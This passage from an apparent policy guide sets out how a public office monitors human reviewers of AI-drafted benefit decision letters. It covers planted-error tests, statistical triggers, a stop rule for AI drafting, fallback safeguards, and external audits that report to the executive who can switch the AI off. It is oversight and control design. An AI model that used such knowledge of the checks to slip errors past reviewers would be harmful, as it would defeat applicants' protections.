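Chance alone can set off the trigger of two falling quarters. Even if nothing has changed, any three quarterly results will be in descending order one time in six. The office should look into two consecutive falls of any size, and act if they total at least ten percentage points. With 180 planted errors a quarter, a fall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

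When the trigger goes off, the analyst first checks whether the test cases have become harder, the AI or the screen has changed, or reviewers have had more than six letters an hour. The manager looks at the reviewers only after these checks, and she has one quarter to fix the problem.

### When the check cannot be restored

Sometimes the catch rate won't recover. The errors may have become too subtle for a ten-minute check, or the office may be unable to recruit anyone who knows the rules. The office will be tempted to carry on because the signatures still reassure people. It should agree in advance on a rule for when to stop, and let the head of internal audit apply it.

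The office might set a rule to stop relying on reviewers' checks in any area where they catch fewer than 60% of planted errors over the two quarters after an attempted repair. It would then send no AI-drafted letters in that area until another safeguard is ready. Two quarters provide about 120 planted errors, so a result of 60% would put the true catch rate between about 51% and 68%, below the 80% the office had planned on.

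The replacement depends on the error. For large awards, a program can recalculate the amount and compare it with the documents. The analyst can test the program on the same planted errors, and the office should adopt it only if it catches at least 80% of them.

Refusals are harder. The office could first send a letter saying that it intends to refuse, listing the documents it relied on and giving the applicant 14 days to reply. Applicants know their own circumstances and may notice that a document is missing. But people close to eviction don't always open their post, so someone would have to phone those who don't respond. Alternatively, staff could decide these claims without the AI. At 45 minutes each, 30 refusals a day would take 22.5 hours instead of five, so the office would have to hire three or four more people.

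The legal safeguards for automated decisions will apply wherever no person meaningfully checks the decision. Reviewers should also keep checking a small random sample, so that the office can measure how well the new safeguard performs and retain some knowledge of the work.

### Who audits the reviewers

Internal audit examines the reviewers' work during the year. But the head of internal audit also approves the test cases, chooses the samples and decides appeals, so someone from outside the organisation needs to judge independently whether the whole arrangement works. Two public authorities could lend each other an auditor for three days a year at little cost.

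The most persuasive evidence that reviewers catch errors is a test the office didn't design. A written policy, a training certificate or a signature on every letter shouldn't convince an outsider, since an office can produce all of these without catching a single error. In the test, the auditor puts 30 closed claims with known mistakes through the normal queue over a few weeks. One member of staff, who is neither a reviewer nor the analyst, knows about them and makes sure no letter goes out.

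If the reviewers catch 24 of the 30 errors, their true catch rate is probably between 63% and 90%. That range is too wide to tell a good team from a fair one, but the test can still identify a sham review, because a team with a true catch rate of 30% would almost never find 24.

The auditor can do several other things in three days:

- Divide the number of checked letters by the reviewers' actual hours. If 90 letters came out of nine hours, each check took six minutes, whatever the procedure requires.
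- Follow one concern from the first error to the corrected letters, using the original records and not the office's summary.
- Recheck 50 approved letters from the riskiest group without seeing the reviewer's reasons.
- Ask each reviewer in private when they last stopped a letter, and what happened to them afterwards.

A believable record contains failures, such as missed tests, concerns that took too long to resolve and appeals that managers lost. If the office shows the auditor a year of perfect scores, the most likely explanation is that its tests are too easy. The auditor should send the report to the executive who can switch the AI off, with a copy to the reviewers.
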